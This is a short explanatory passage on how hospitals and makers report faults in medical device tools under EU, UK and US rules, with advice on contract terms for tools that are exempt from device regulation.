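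A hospital that finds a fault in the tool should tell the maker the same day, because only the maker can see whether other hospitals have it too. Under the EU's device rules, the maker must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died or their health has seriously and unexpectedly worsened. In Britain, hospital staff can report directly to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme.

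If a device may have caused a death, an American hospital must report it to both the FDA and the maker within 10 working days. If it may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report that to the maker within the same period. These duties may offer little protection when a tool is exempt from the device rules or the FDA has chosen not to enforce them. The contract for such a tool should therefore require the maker to investigate incidents by a fixed date and to warn every other customer if it finds a fault. The hospital can also send the FDA a voluntary report.
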